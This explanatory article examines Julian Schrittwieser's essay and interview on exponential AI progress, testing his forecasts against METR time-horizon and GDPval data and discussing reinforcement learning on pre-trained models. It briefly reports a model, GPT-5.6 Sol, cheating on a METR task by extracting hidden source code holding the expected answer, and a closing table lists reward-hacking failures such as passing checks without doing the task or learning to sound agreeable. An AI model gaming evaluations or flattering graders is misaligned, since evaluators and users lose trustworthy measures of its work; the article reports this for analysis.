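# Julian Schrittwieser's podcast interviews on AI progress after his essay on the exponential

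## The essay and the interview that followed it

Julian Schrittwieser is an Austrian AI researcher who spent ten years at Google DeepMind, where he helped build the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Since October 2024 he has worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On 27 September 2025 he published a short essay, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", on his personal blog. He argued that public commentary judges AI by its current mistakes and so misses how fast it is improving, and he made three dated forecasts for 2026 and 2027. On 23 October he discussed the essay for about 70 minutes with the venture capitalist Matt Turck on Turck's MAD Podcast. They also discussed how the labs train their models, whether AI can make scientific discoveries, and how it might affect work.

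### From Go to Anthropic

Schrittwieser has spent most of his career on one line of research, which he and his colleagues kept making more general. AlphaGo learned partly from human games and in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that this happened a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Fortune (2020) reported that MuZero then learned all three board games, and a set of Atari video games, without being given the rules.

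He later turned to mathematics. AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check, and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) equated this result with a silver medal. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), including Schrittwieser, published the full method more than a year later in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Schrittwieser had left for Anthropic by then.

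Schrittwieser had already watched experts get a timetable badly wrong. On Stack Overflow's *Podcast 317* (2021), when he was a staff software engineer at DeepMind, he touched on the theme of his 2025 essay in passing, mentioning that AlphaGo had beaten professionals "many years before many people expected this". He introduced himself then as someone trying to make a family of algorithms more general and more useful on real problems, and four years later he was predicting dates for changes to the whole economy.

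He was also doing so as an employee of a company that gains when people believe in fast progress. Investors put new money into Anthropic in a deal made public in the same month as the essay, according to *Anthropic* (2025), an article by Baillie Gifford, one of those investors. By November 2026 the company was heading for a stock-market listing and its founders were about to become multibillionaires, according to Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026). This doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to separate the claims that anyone can check from those that only people inside the labs can. The essay is much stronger than the interview in this respect, because its evidence consists of published measurements by two other organisations, one of them a competitor of Anthropic.

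### The argument of the essay

Schrittwieser starts his essay with the early weeks of Covid-19, when anyone who extended the case curve could see a global pandemic coming, yet politicians and journalists kept treating it as remote or local. He thinks commentators are repeating the error with AI. They watch a model write a program, notice the bugs, and conclude that AI will never do the job properly. Or they try two successive models, feel little difference in conversation, and decide that progress has stalled. Schrittwieser said on X that he wrote the essay because, while working at a frontier lab (one of the companies that train the most capable models), he was often surprised by "how unaware of current AI progress public discussions are".

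The comparison to an epidemic helps correct the mistake of judging the future by the present level. A quantity that doubles on a schedule looks unimpressive until shortly before it becomes overwhelming. But the comparison gives no reason to think that AI is on such a schedule. An epidemic grows exponentially because each infected person infects several more, and it slows when it runs short of people to infect. AI progress has no mechanism that simple behind it, so the case for exponential progress has to rest on the measurements.

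His main one comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's researchers assemble a set of tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. The tasks run from single simple actions up to eight-hour research problems, according to Seth and Andrey, in *Are We There Yet*, a podcast discussion of METR's paper. The researchers then give the same tasks to an AI model and fit a curve to the results:

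p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled human, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time.

The hours in this measure are how long a task takes a human. If a model finishes an engineer's day of work in twenty minutes, the task still counts as a day, and working on something for thirty hours does not by itself give a model a thirty-hour time horizon.

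METR plotted the time horizons of the best models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line, which means the time horizon was doubling steadily, about every seven months. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. Schrittwieser was writing about seven months after that model's release, so he could check the trend against newer models. It had held. The newest models, including GPT-5, had passed two hours and lay slightly above the line. One further doubling is a small test, but METR had published its rate before those models came out, so it could not have fitted the line to them.

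Schrittwieser raises the objection that software may be a special case, because engineers at AI labs know that work best and may have tuned their models to it. He answers with GDPval, a test that OpenAI had released a few days before. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations in nine industries. Each task requires a piece of real work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compare a human's version with a model's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie. A model matches the experts when it wins or ties about half the time.

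On this test GPT-5 came close to the human professionals and Claude Opus 4.1 came closer. Schrittwieser commends OpenAI for publishing a result in which another lab's model did best. (The other lab was his employer.)

GDPval gives Schrittwieser evidence from more industries, but it is a different kind of evidence from METR's. Each task is fully specified and ends in one product, so the test reveals little about whether a model can stay on track through a long job. The score is also a percentage, so it cannot keep doubling as a time horizon can. The essay therefore has a trend of several years in software and a much shorter one in other industries, and its predictions about those industries rely on the shorter one.

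From the two together he concludes that it would be extremely surprising if improvement suddenly stopped. Extending the lines gives him his forecasts:

- By mid-2026, models will be able to work autonomously for a full day, meaning eight working hours.
- Before the end of 2026, at least one model will match the performance of human experts across many industries.
- By the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

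### How far the lines support the dates

Schrittwieser describes the extrapolation as relatively conservative. Whether that is true of the eight-hour forecast depends on the doubling time used. If the time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, after m months it is H₀ × 2^(m/d). Getting from two hours to eight takes two doublings.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Eight hours, starting from two hours in August 2025 |
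|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | October 2026 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | June 2026 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | April 2026 |
| 3 months | 16-fold | February 2026 |

The best models in August 2025 had a time horizon a little above two hours, which brings the October date forward by about a month. Meeting the mid-2026 date still requires a doubling time of less than six months. In *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, the speaker extrapolates from METR's seven-month doubling time and predicts a full day's intellectual work by early 2027. Schrittwieser's date is at least six months earlier, though he also used METR's data. Presumably he gave weight to the latest models, which were ahead of the trend.

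In the talk, the speaker also ties his dates to success rates, whereas Schrittwieser names none. The speaker gives early 2027 for a 50% success rate and suggests perhaps 2028 for a higher one. METR's curve for 80% success has the same slope as its 50% curve but sits lower, so models reach any given task length later at 80%. If "able to work autonomously for a full day" means a time horizon of eight hours, as the derivation from METR's graph implies, a model could satisfy Schrittwieser's forecast while failing half of its day-long tasks, though an employer would probably expect a higher success rate.

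Eight hours is near the top of the range of METR's original tasks, which leaves few longer ones for finding where a model at that level begins to fail. It is also unsettled how closely the tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's David Rein was still discussing their realism at some length in January 2026, in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

The other two forecasts are less precise. Schrittwieser sets no thresholds for "match", "many industries" or "frequently", and he does not name the test that would decide whether the forecasts came true. GDPval is the obvious candidate, and a model would count as matching the experts if it won or tied half the comparisons. A sceptic could accept that result and still doubt that the model can do the experts' jobs, since a job involves more than a series of well-specified assignments.

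### What the interview adds

The MAD Podcast titled the episode "Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?". No other long interview with Schrittwieser about the essay had surfaced by December 2026, so it is the main source for how he defends and extends his argument.

The largest addition is an account of method. The essay is about how fast models improve and has very little on why they do. In announcing the episode, Schrittwieser picked out reinforcement learning, "why it unlocks Agents", and scaling, and the show's own billing added Move 37 and a Nobel Prize for AI. (Move 37 was an unexpected move by AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol, and people in the field use it as shorthand for a machine finding something that experts had missed.)

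In pre-training, a developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. The model learns language, facts and some ability to reason, but it gets no practice at completing a task. In reinforcement learning, or RL, the model makes attempts at a task, and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. AlphaZero learned its games this way, and the labs now apply RL to pre-trained language models to turn them into agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a goal.

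In the essay Schrittwieser argues from other people's graphs, but on the podcast he also draws on what he has seen himself. "We are not seeing any slowdown of progress", he says, as quoted in *Quote*, a page by the consultancy Global Advisors, and he describes talk of an AI bubble as divorced from what the frontier labs were seeing. The episode's chapter list opens with nearly the same words about a slowdown.

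His position on the bubble is narrower than that line suggests. According to Global Advisors, he distinguishes the frontier labs, which have real revenue, from the wider AI business, where valuations may well be inflated. The distinction is sensible. A technology can improve on schedule while investors who overpaid for it lose their money, as many did with Victorian railways, so evidence that models are improving does not show that any particular company is worth its price.

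He also gives a faster rate. The consultancy, Global Advisors, quotes him as saying that "every three to four months" a model can do a task twice as long as before, completely on its own. That is about double METR's long-run pace, and it implies eight-fold to sixteen-fold growth in a year, against a little over three-fold. At the faster rate, the eight-hour forecast really is conservative, by a couple of months or more. But the seven-month rate came from a published study with a described method, while Global Advisors traces the faster one to direct observation and internal benchmarks at labs such as Anthropic, which outsiders cannot inspect. A listener who discounts testimony from interested parties should use the slower rate, which puts the date in the autumn of 2026.

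The recording is the primary source for what he said. The written evidence is more limited. It consists of the show's notes and chapter headings, his own post, and passages quoted by Global Advisors, a consultancy that gives no timestamps and mixes the quotations with its own interpretation.

Another summary, Learning Library's *AI’s Exponential Rise Defies Bubble Narrative*, needs more care. It is the transcript of a twenty-minute video in which a commentator explains the essay and the interview and adds his own opinions. He attributes to Schrittwieser a claim that ten-fold productivity is 18 months away, which is not among the essay's forecasts. He describes METR's finding as a rise from 15-minute tasks to two-hour tasks in seven months, which would be three doublings, but shortly afterwards gives the doubling time as seven months. He also credits GDPval with "the same doubling pattern",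 though a score capped at 100% cannot keep doubling for long. He says only once that he is going further than Schrittwieser does, so listeners have to identify the other instances themselves.

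## Why he expects progress to continue

On the podcast, Schrittwieser says that people inside the frontier labs see no slowdown, and that the length of task a model can do on its own doubles every three to four months. He argues that longer tasks are worth more, so task length tracks economic value. He concludes that the trend should continue for another year or two. This short period makes his claim easier to test than most predictions about AI, and nearly fourteen months of it had passed by December 2026.

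### No slowdown from the inside

Schrittwieser works at a frontier lab and sees models before the public does, so he is well placed to judge the next few months of progress, even though he has a stake in the answer. METR's later measurements support his view. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's summary of the findings, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding.

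Outsiders still have little information about Anthropic itself. METR spent part of October 2026 examining how much AI speeds up research there. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers still have to take a good deal on trust.

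There is also a conceptual objection. We can only say whether progress is slowing if we have a scale on which equal steps are equal improvements, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no such scale, and that every available measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it. He would therefore reject both "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI is hitting a wall". This weakens Schrittwieser's general statements more than his forecasts, because a prediction that models will reach eight-hour tasks only requires a way to measure task length in hours.

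### Two rates from one graph

METR's data can give either the essay's doubling time of seven months or the interview's three to four, depending on how far back one starts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. Two months before the interview, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

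METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, enlarging the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimating the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time was 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024, so the choice of starting year alone can more than halve the estimate. A fit over a longer period is steadier because no single model moves it much, but a shorter one is the better guide if something really changed in 2024.

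*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months in METR's November update. The rate Schrittwieser gave in the interview was closer to this than the published long-run rate was.

To turn a rate into a date, multiply the doubling time by the number of doublings needed:

time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ start)

Schrittwieser's forecast depends on the starting point as well as the rate of progress, and METR changed the starting point after he made the forecast. METR originally estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 138 minutes, then revised it to 214 minutes using a larger set of tasks.

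| GPT-5's time horizon, August 2025 | Doublings to eight hours | Date at 7 months | Date at 3 to 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes (rounded) | 2.0 | October 2026 | February to April 2026 |
| 138 minutes (first estimate) | 1.8 | August 2026 | January to March 2026 |
| 214 minutes (revised estimate) | 1.2 | April 2026 | November to December 2025 |

Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes, even the old rate of doubling every seven months would have met the mid-2026 date. In March 2026 METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Even if GPT-5's figure is cut by the full 20%, the seven-month rate still gives June 2026. The forecast was safer than it looked, partly because models were already more capable than anyone had measured.

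### Eight hours, on paper and at work

METR's central time-horizon estimate passed eight hours in February 2026, about four months ahead of Schrittwieser's date. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5.3 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. According to Faisal, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, by November.

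The February estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it did not by itself rule out a time horizon below eight hours. METR had run short of hard tasks. The January set included 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of them, using estimates for the rest. With so few long tasks, a handful of successes can shift the result. *How to game the METR plot* similarly suggests that luck or overfitting on the longest tasks could raise an earlier Claude model's score.

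The problem grew worse over the spring. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. For instance, the model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task. The November update added much longer tasks, though Faisal notes that most of their human completion times are again estimates. The later results still make it very likely that models have passed eight hours on METR's kind of task, but they are much weaker evidence for any exact number.

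A 50% success rate is also far from reliable, though it doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of succeeding at each task. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such a model could be very useful to an employer who knew which tasks fell into which group, but any other employer would have to check all its work.

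METR's curve gives a rough idea of how long greater reliability takes. If β, the steepness of the curve, is 1, a model succeeds on 80% of tasks of a given length once its 50% time horizon is four times that length. Going from 50% to 80% therefore takes two doublings, or about eight months if the horizon doubles every four months. Reaching 99% requires a horizon 99 times the task length, which takes between six and seven doublings, or more than two years. METR expects higher success rates to follow a similar trend but does not report a 99% time horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

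The forecast also specified that models would work "autonomously". In September, Fortune (2026) reported on OpenAI's data about its own staff's use of agents. More than half of the successful tasks on which agents had worked for four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. These hours are running time, not equivalent human work, so the figure can't be compared directly with METR's. But it is closer to the plain meaning of working alone for a full day, and by that standard the forecast was at best partly right in autumn 2026. The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though OpenAI's definition includes human direction.

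### Does a longer task mean a more valuable one?

Schrittwieser's link from task length to economic value is plausible, since someone who can be left alone with a week's project is usually worth more than someone who needs a new instruction every ten minutes. But other things also make work hard, and METR's tasks leave out several of them. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR advises treating a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer with little context, since an employee who knows the project would often be faster. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results fall substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

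One study listed in METR's *Notes* examined code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, and that had passed its automatic checks. Project maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of them.

Schrittwieser is wary of public benchmarks. In the interview he cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it, and he prefers to judge a model by using it for real work. His advice is sound, and GPT-5.6 Sol's search for hidden answers is a literal example of the problem. But the same principle raises doubts about his own argument, because METR's graph had become one of the most famous measurements in AI and GDPval came from a company that sells the models it tests.

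By late 2026 there was some evidence of the kind he prefers, and it was less favorable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' AI use. According to Faisal's summary of Naam, the time horizon for real tasks at 80% success was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from METR's data were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

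Naam's ratios rely partly on estimates, because he did not have METR measurements for every model and estimated them from ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. Employees also choose which tasks to hand over, and some of those tasks may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. He has no comparable data from Anthropic. Still, these errors would have to be very large to eliminate a gap of more than thirty times.

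Schrittwieser's argument depends more on whether the gap between METR's tasks and real work grows than on how large it is. If real work were always 30 times harder for models than METR's tasks, it would trail the benchmark by about five doublings, or some 20 months at four months each, and then follow the same path. METR reports something like this across fields, with similar exponential trends at different levels. But Naam argues that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether this will continue, but if it does, benchmark doublings will bring less and less practical value, and the inference from task length to economic impact will fail.

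The forecast that a model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026 has the same problem. It came true early on GDPval. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons with professionals, well above the 50% that counts as parity. Measures based on whole jobs give the opposite result. In April, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. These findings apparently came from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on complete commissions.

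The two results are compatible, because a freelance project, unlike a single GDPval task, fails if any essential part of it is unusable. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises the care that went into GDPval but considers benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI can do a job, and compares relying on them to searching under a streetlight. Schrittwieser's forecast was right about matching experts on well-specified assignments, which his essay had used GDPval to measure, but it was wrong, at least as of that spring, if "match the performance of human experts" means finishing the projects that clients pay experts for.

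### How much weight the line can bear

Several researchers have tested whether METR's trend holds when the statistics behind it are changed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

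This is expected, because if every human time is too high by the same factor, every time horizon is too, and the whole line on a logarithmic graph moves up without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a four-month doubling time. A constant error of this size could therefore move the date of a milestone by several months, but it could not turn fast growth into slow growth, as an error that grows with task length could. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR's stronger human testers may have taken the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check.

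In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether all doublings of the time horizon are equally hard. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he estimated how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it climbs at a nearly constant rate with each doubling. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are ten-fold increases.

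GPT-4 had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour, so the frontier crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. That may explain some of the apparent acceleration in those years. The doublings since then fall outside this stretch and have been at least as fast.

Fitting a straight line to the data does not explain why progress has followed it. METR prefers an exponential to an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, but it also points out that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. The data could not show a bend before it began. At the AI Engineer conference in 2025, METR's Joel Becker defended straight lines as a forecasting default because they had persisted through very large changes in scale. He allowed that slower growth in computing power and other inputs could flatten the line, and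 that another advance as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could steepen it.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, attributes the recent pace to labs rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when that share can no longer rise so quickly. This is probably the best argument for Schrittwieser's caution in promising only a year or two of continued progress, though METR's November figures showed no such slowdown yet.

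### A fast ramp without a jump

Schrittwieser expects AI to improve rapidly but smoothly, with no model suddenly far ahead of all earlier ones. Progress up to his interview supports this view. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt revisited his earlier view that much larger RL runs might push time horizons to eight hours by then. Labs had scaled up RL and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4, and progress was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

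Steady progress can reasonably seem sudden to someone in a particular job, such as an accountant or a programmer. With β again set to 1, a model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds at 11% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour time horizon succeeds at 89%. That increase in time horizon takes six doublings, or two years at four months each. MIT FutureTech similarly describes METR's work as evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years.

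Schrittwieser expects smooth progress, and the main way he could be wrong is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Better models make researchers more productive, but research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, and experiments still need time and computing power. If these effects roughly balance, AI can do more and more of the work while progress continues at its old rate instead of jumping.

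OpenAI's description of its own research in September 2026 partly fits that picture. Its researchers were contributing code faster, and Fortune reported that in mid-August they ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. It still thought agents were speeding up its research meaningfully, so the forces may not balance exactly.

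At Anthropic the effect may be larger. According to Newsroom America, METR claimed in a redacted assessment that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress there. Even if that is right, it would at most halve the doubling time, say from four months to two. The trend would become much steeper and soon make a large difference, but there would be no sudden jump. The public trend has not steepened like this so far. The doubling time in METR's November update was 3.6 months, no shorter than the 89 days it had calculated in January for models since 2024.

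Schrittwieser forecasts that models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027. Tasks that require judgement look like the hardest part of that forecast to meet. In METR's November update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by models useful. According to Newsroom America, though, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

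## Reinforcement learning on top of pre-training

Schrittwieser thinks the labs' current method, pre-training a model on human text and then improving it with RL, is enough for the next stage of progress. This is slightly surprising coming from him, because one of the best-known results of his career is that a Go program became stronger when its developers stopped training it on human games.

### From human games to a learned world model

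Go offers about 250 legal moves per turn over about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every line of play. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used neural networks to narrow the search. They trained a policy network, which suggests moves, on 30 million positions from human games, then improved it with RL by playing it against earlier versions of itself. They also trained a value network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, their program, AlphaGo, searched a tree of possible continuations. It used a policy network to pick moves worth exploring, and combined the value network with fast simulated games to evaluate the resulting positions.

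The policy network trained with RL beat the one trained only on human moves in more than 80% of their games. Yet AlphaGo played better when its search used the human-trained network. The researchers attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best one. Language models later showed a similar narrowing.

AlphaGo Zero started with random play and played against itself, using search to choose its moves. Its network then learned to predict those moves and the eventual winner, which made the next round of search stronger. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

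AlphaZero applied the same approach to Go, chess and shogi, given only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used the same algorithm to train a separate network for each game. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish without losing any, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

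AlphaZero still needed the rules to work out what position each move would produce. MuZero learned to do this too, using a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that turns what the program sees into a set of numbers and updates them for each imagined action. The numbers don't have to reproduce the board or the screen. They can represent anything that helps predict the immediate reward, the best next move and the eventual outcome.

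MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, its learned model worked as well as a perfect simulator, even when MuZero searched for ten seconds per move instead of the roughly 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari, extra search helped much less and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

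### Do language models have a world model?

Schrittwieser thinks language models already have an implicit world model. Learning Library's commentator describes this as the ability to predict consequences well enough to plan a solution with several steps, much as AlphaGo looked several moves ahead. A language model has no separate component for simulating outcomes, so the claim is that this ability developed inside the network as a by-product of predicting text.

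MuZero gives the idea some support. Its world model did not have to resemble the world, and it played Atari well even when it chose moves with its policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that training had built the benefits of search into that network. A language model might also plan without visible search.

MuZero learned from what happened after its own actions, while a language model starts with what people have written. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, considers this difference fundamental. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argues that language models mimic people, and that predicting what a person would say is not the same as predicting what will happen.

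This seems too strong. Much text records outcomes, such as a program followed by its output or an experiment followed by its result, and a model has to predict some of those outcomes to predict the text well. The resulting knowledge is probably uneven, though, and best where people write down what happened. If MuZero's Atari results are a guide, a model with an inaccurate picture of a task will gain little from more planning.

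### Why start from human text

The practical reason is that a beginner at a hard task earns almost no rewards to learn from. A short calculation, which is not Schrittwieser's, shows how bad the problem is. Suppose a model passes a task with probability p and the only feedback is pass or fail. On average, each attempt then provides at most H(p) bits of information:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

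Labs commonly have the model attempt each problem several times and reward the attempts that do better than the group's average. Most of the runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 attempts per problem. If all 16 get the same result, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

| Pass rate | Most information per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same result |
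|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 98% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
| 50% | 1 bit | almost zero |

A model that passes 1% of the time therefore gets at most about a twelfth as much information per attempt as one that passes half the time. Pre-training helps by raising the model's pass rate above such low levels before RL begins.

AlphaZero could start from nothing because self-play kept its results informative throughout training. A program playing an equally strong copy of itself wins about half of the decisive games, whether it is a novice or a champion. Search also gave it a better move to imitate at every turn. Web Directions' *Eric Jang*, a set of notes on an interview about rebuilding AlphaGo, contrasts this with simple RL, in which a rare reward after a long series of actions makes learning unstable and inefficient. A model fixing a bug has no equally matched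 opponent, so if it can't program at all, it will fail every time.

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, ran into this problem with an agent that was supposed to learn to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), released six days before Schrittwieser's interview, he recalls that the agent stumbled around and rewards were too rare, so the project made no progress. He now thinks it was far too early, because developers had to build the language model first.

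Schrittwieser says this natural combination took years to arrive because of problems with stability and feedback loops. In pre-training, the text stays the same however badly the model is doing, but in RL the model generates its own training data. A bad update therefore leads to worse attempts, and the next update learns from those. Small technical faults can then matter a lot. Khatri and colleagues found that the software they used to generate attempts calculated slightly different probabilities for the same text than the software they used for training. In one configuration, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the projected ceiling on its pass rate from 52% to 61%.

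### Two objections from autumn 2025

Sutton would rather train systems without human text. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said the method that scales is learning from experience, where "You try things, you see what works". He thinks a system that only imitates has no goal, and that without a goal, no response is better than another.

RL addresses part of Sutton's case. When a developer rewards a model for passing tests, the model has a goal and learns from its own attempts. The other part is harder to answer. Sutton's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, summarises it as the claim that language models can't learn on the job, and that a system that could would not need a separate training phase. At present, a model's weights normally stop changing before customers use it. The model can keep notes, but it doesn't build up skill as an employee does.

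Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call synthetic data (training data that models generate) "a big mistake". Their agents will have to solve the beginner's problem another way. Animals seem to solve it, but Karpathy points out that a zebra can run within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in a great deal. He regards pre-training as a crude substitute for evolution.

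Karpathy therefore agrees with Schrittwieser about the order of the steps, but he calls RL itself terrible, while adding that everything else is much worse. He objects that RL uses a single reward at the end of a long attempt to adjust every step, so the wrong steps in a successful attempt earn credit along with the right ones. He compares this to sucking supervision through a straw. The calculation above supports his objection. In the main setup used by Khatri and colleagues, an attempt could run to more than 14,000 tokens (fragments of words), and a pass/fail reward gives at most one bit of information about the whole attempt.

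An inefficient method can still produce fast progress if someone pays for enough attempts, and that is roughly what happened. Karpathy expected agents to take about a decade to be able to work like employees, and listed continual learning among the missing pieces. By November 2026, without any change to the basic method, models could finish some tasks that take a person a week. This favours Schrittwieser, who only claimed that pre-training and RL would be enough for the next stage.

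METR's tasks need little background knowledge, so they hardly test learning on the job, and the argument about it remains unsettled. Naam found a large gap between these tasks and real work at Google and OpenAI. Such a gap would be expected if learning on the job mattered, but it has several other possible explanations.

### Four kinds of reward

How far RL can go depends on what a developer can reward. Schrittwieser discusses four kinds of reward. The examples here are illustrative.

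| Reward | How it works | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | People choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices | Two explanations of a medical result | The model learns to sound agreeable or confident |
| Rubrics | A grader, often another model, checks the answer against written criteria | A legal memo must cite the main case and give the deadline | The answer meets every criterion and is still poor |
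| Verifiable rewards | A program checks the result | Unit tests for a bug fix | The model passes the check without doing the task |
| Process rewards | A grader scores each step along the way | Marks for every line of a proof | The model writes steps that look right to the grader |

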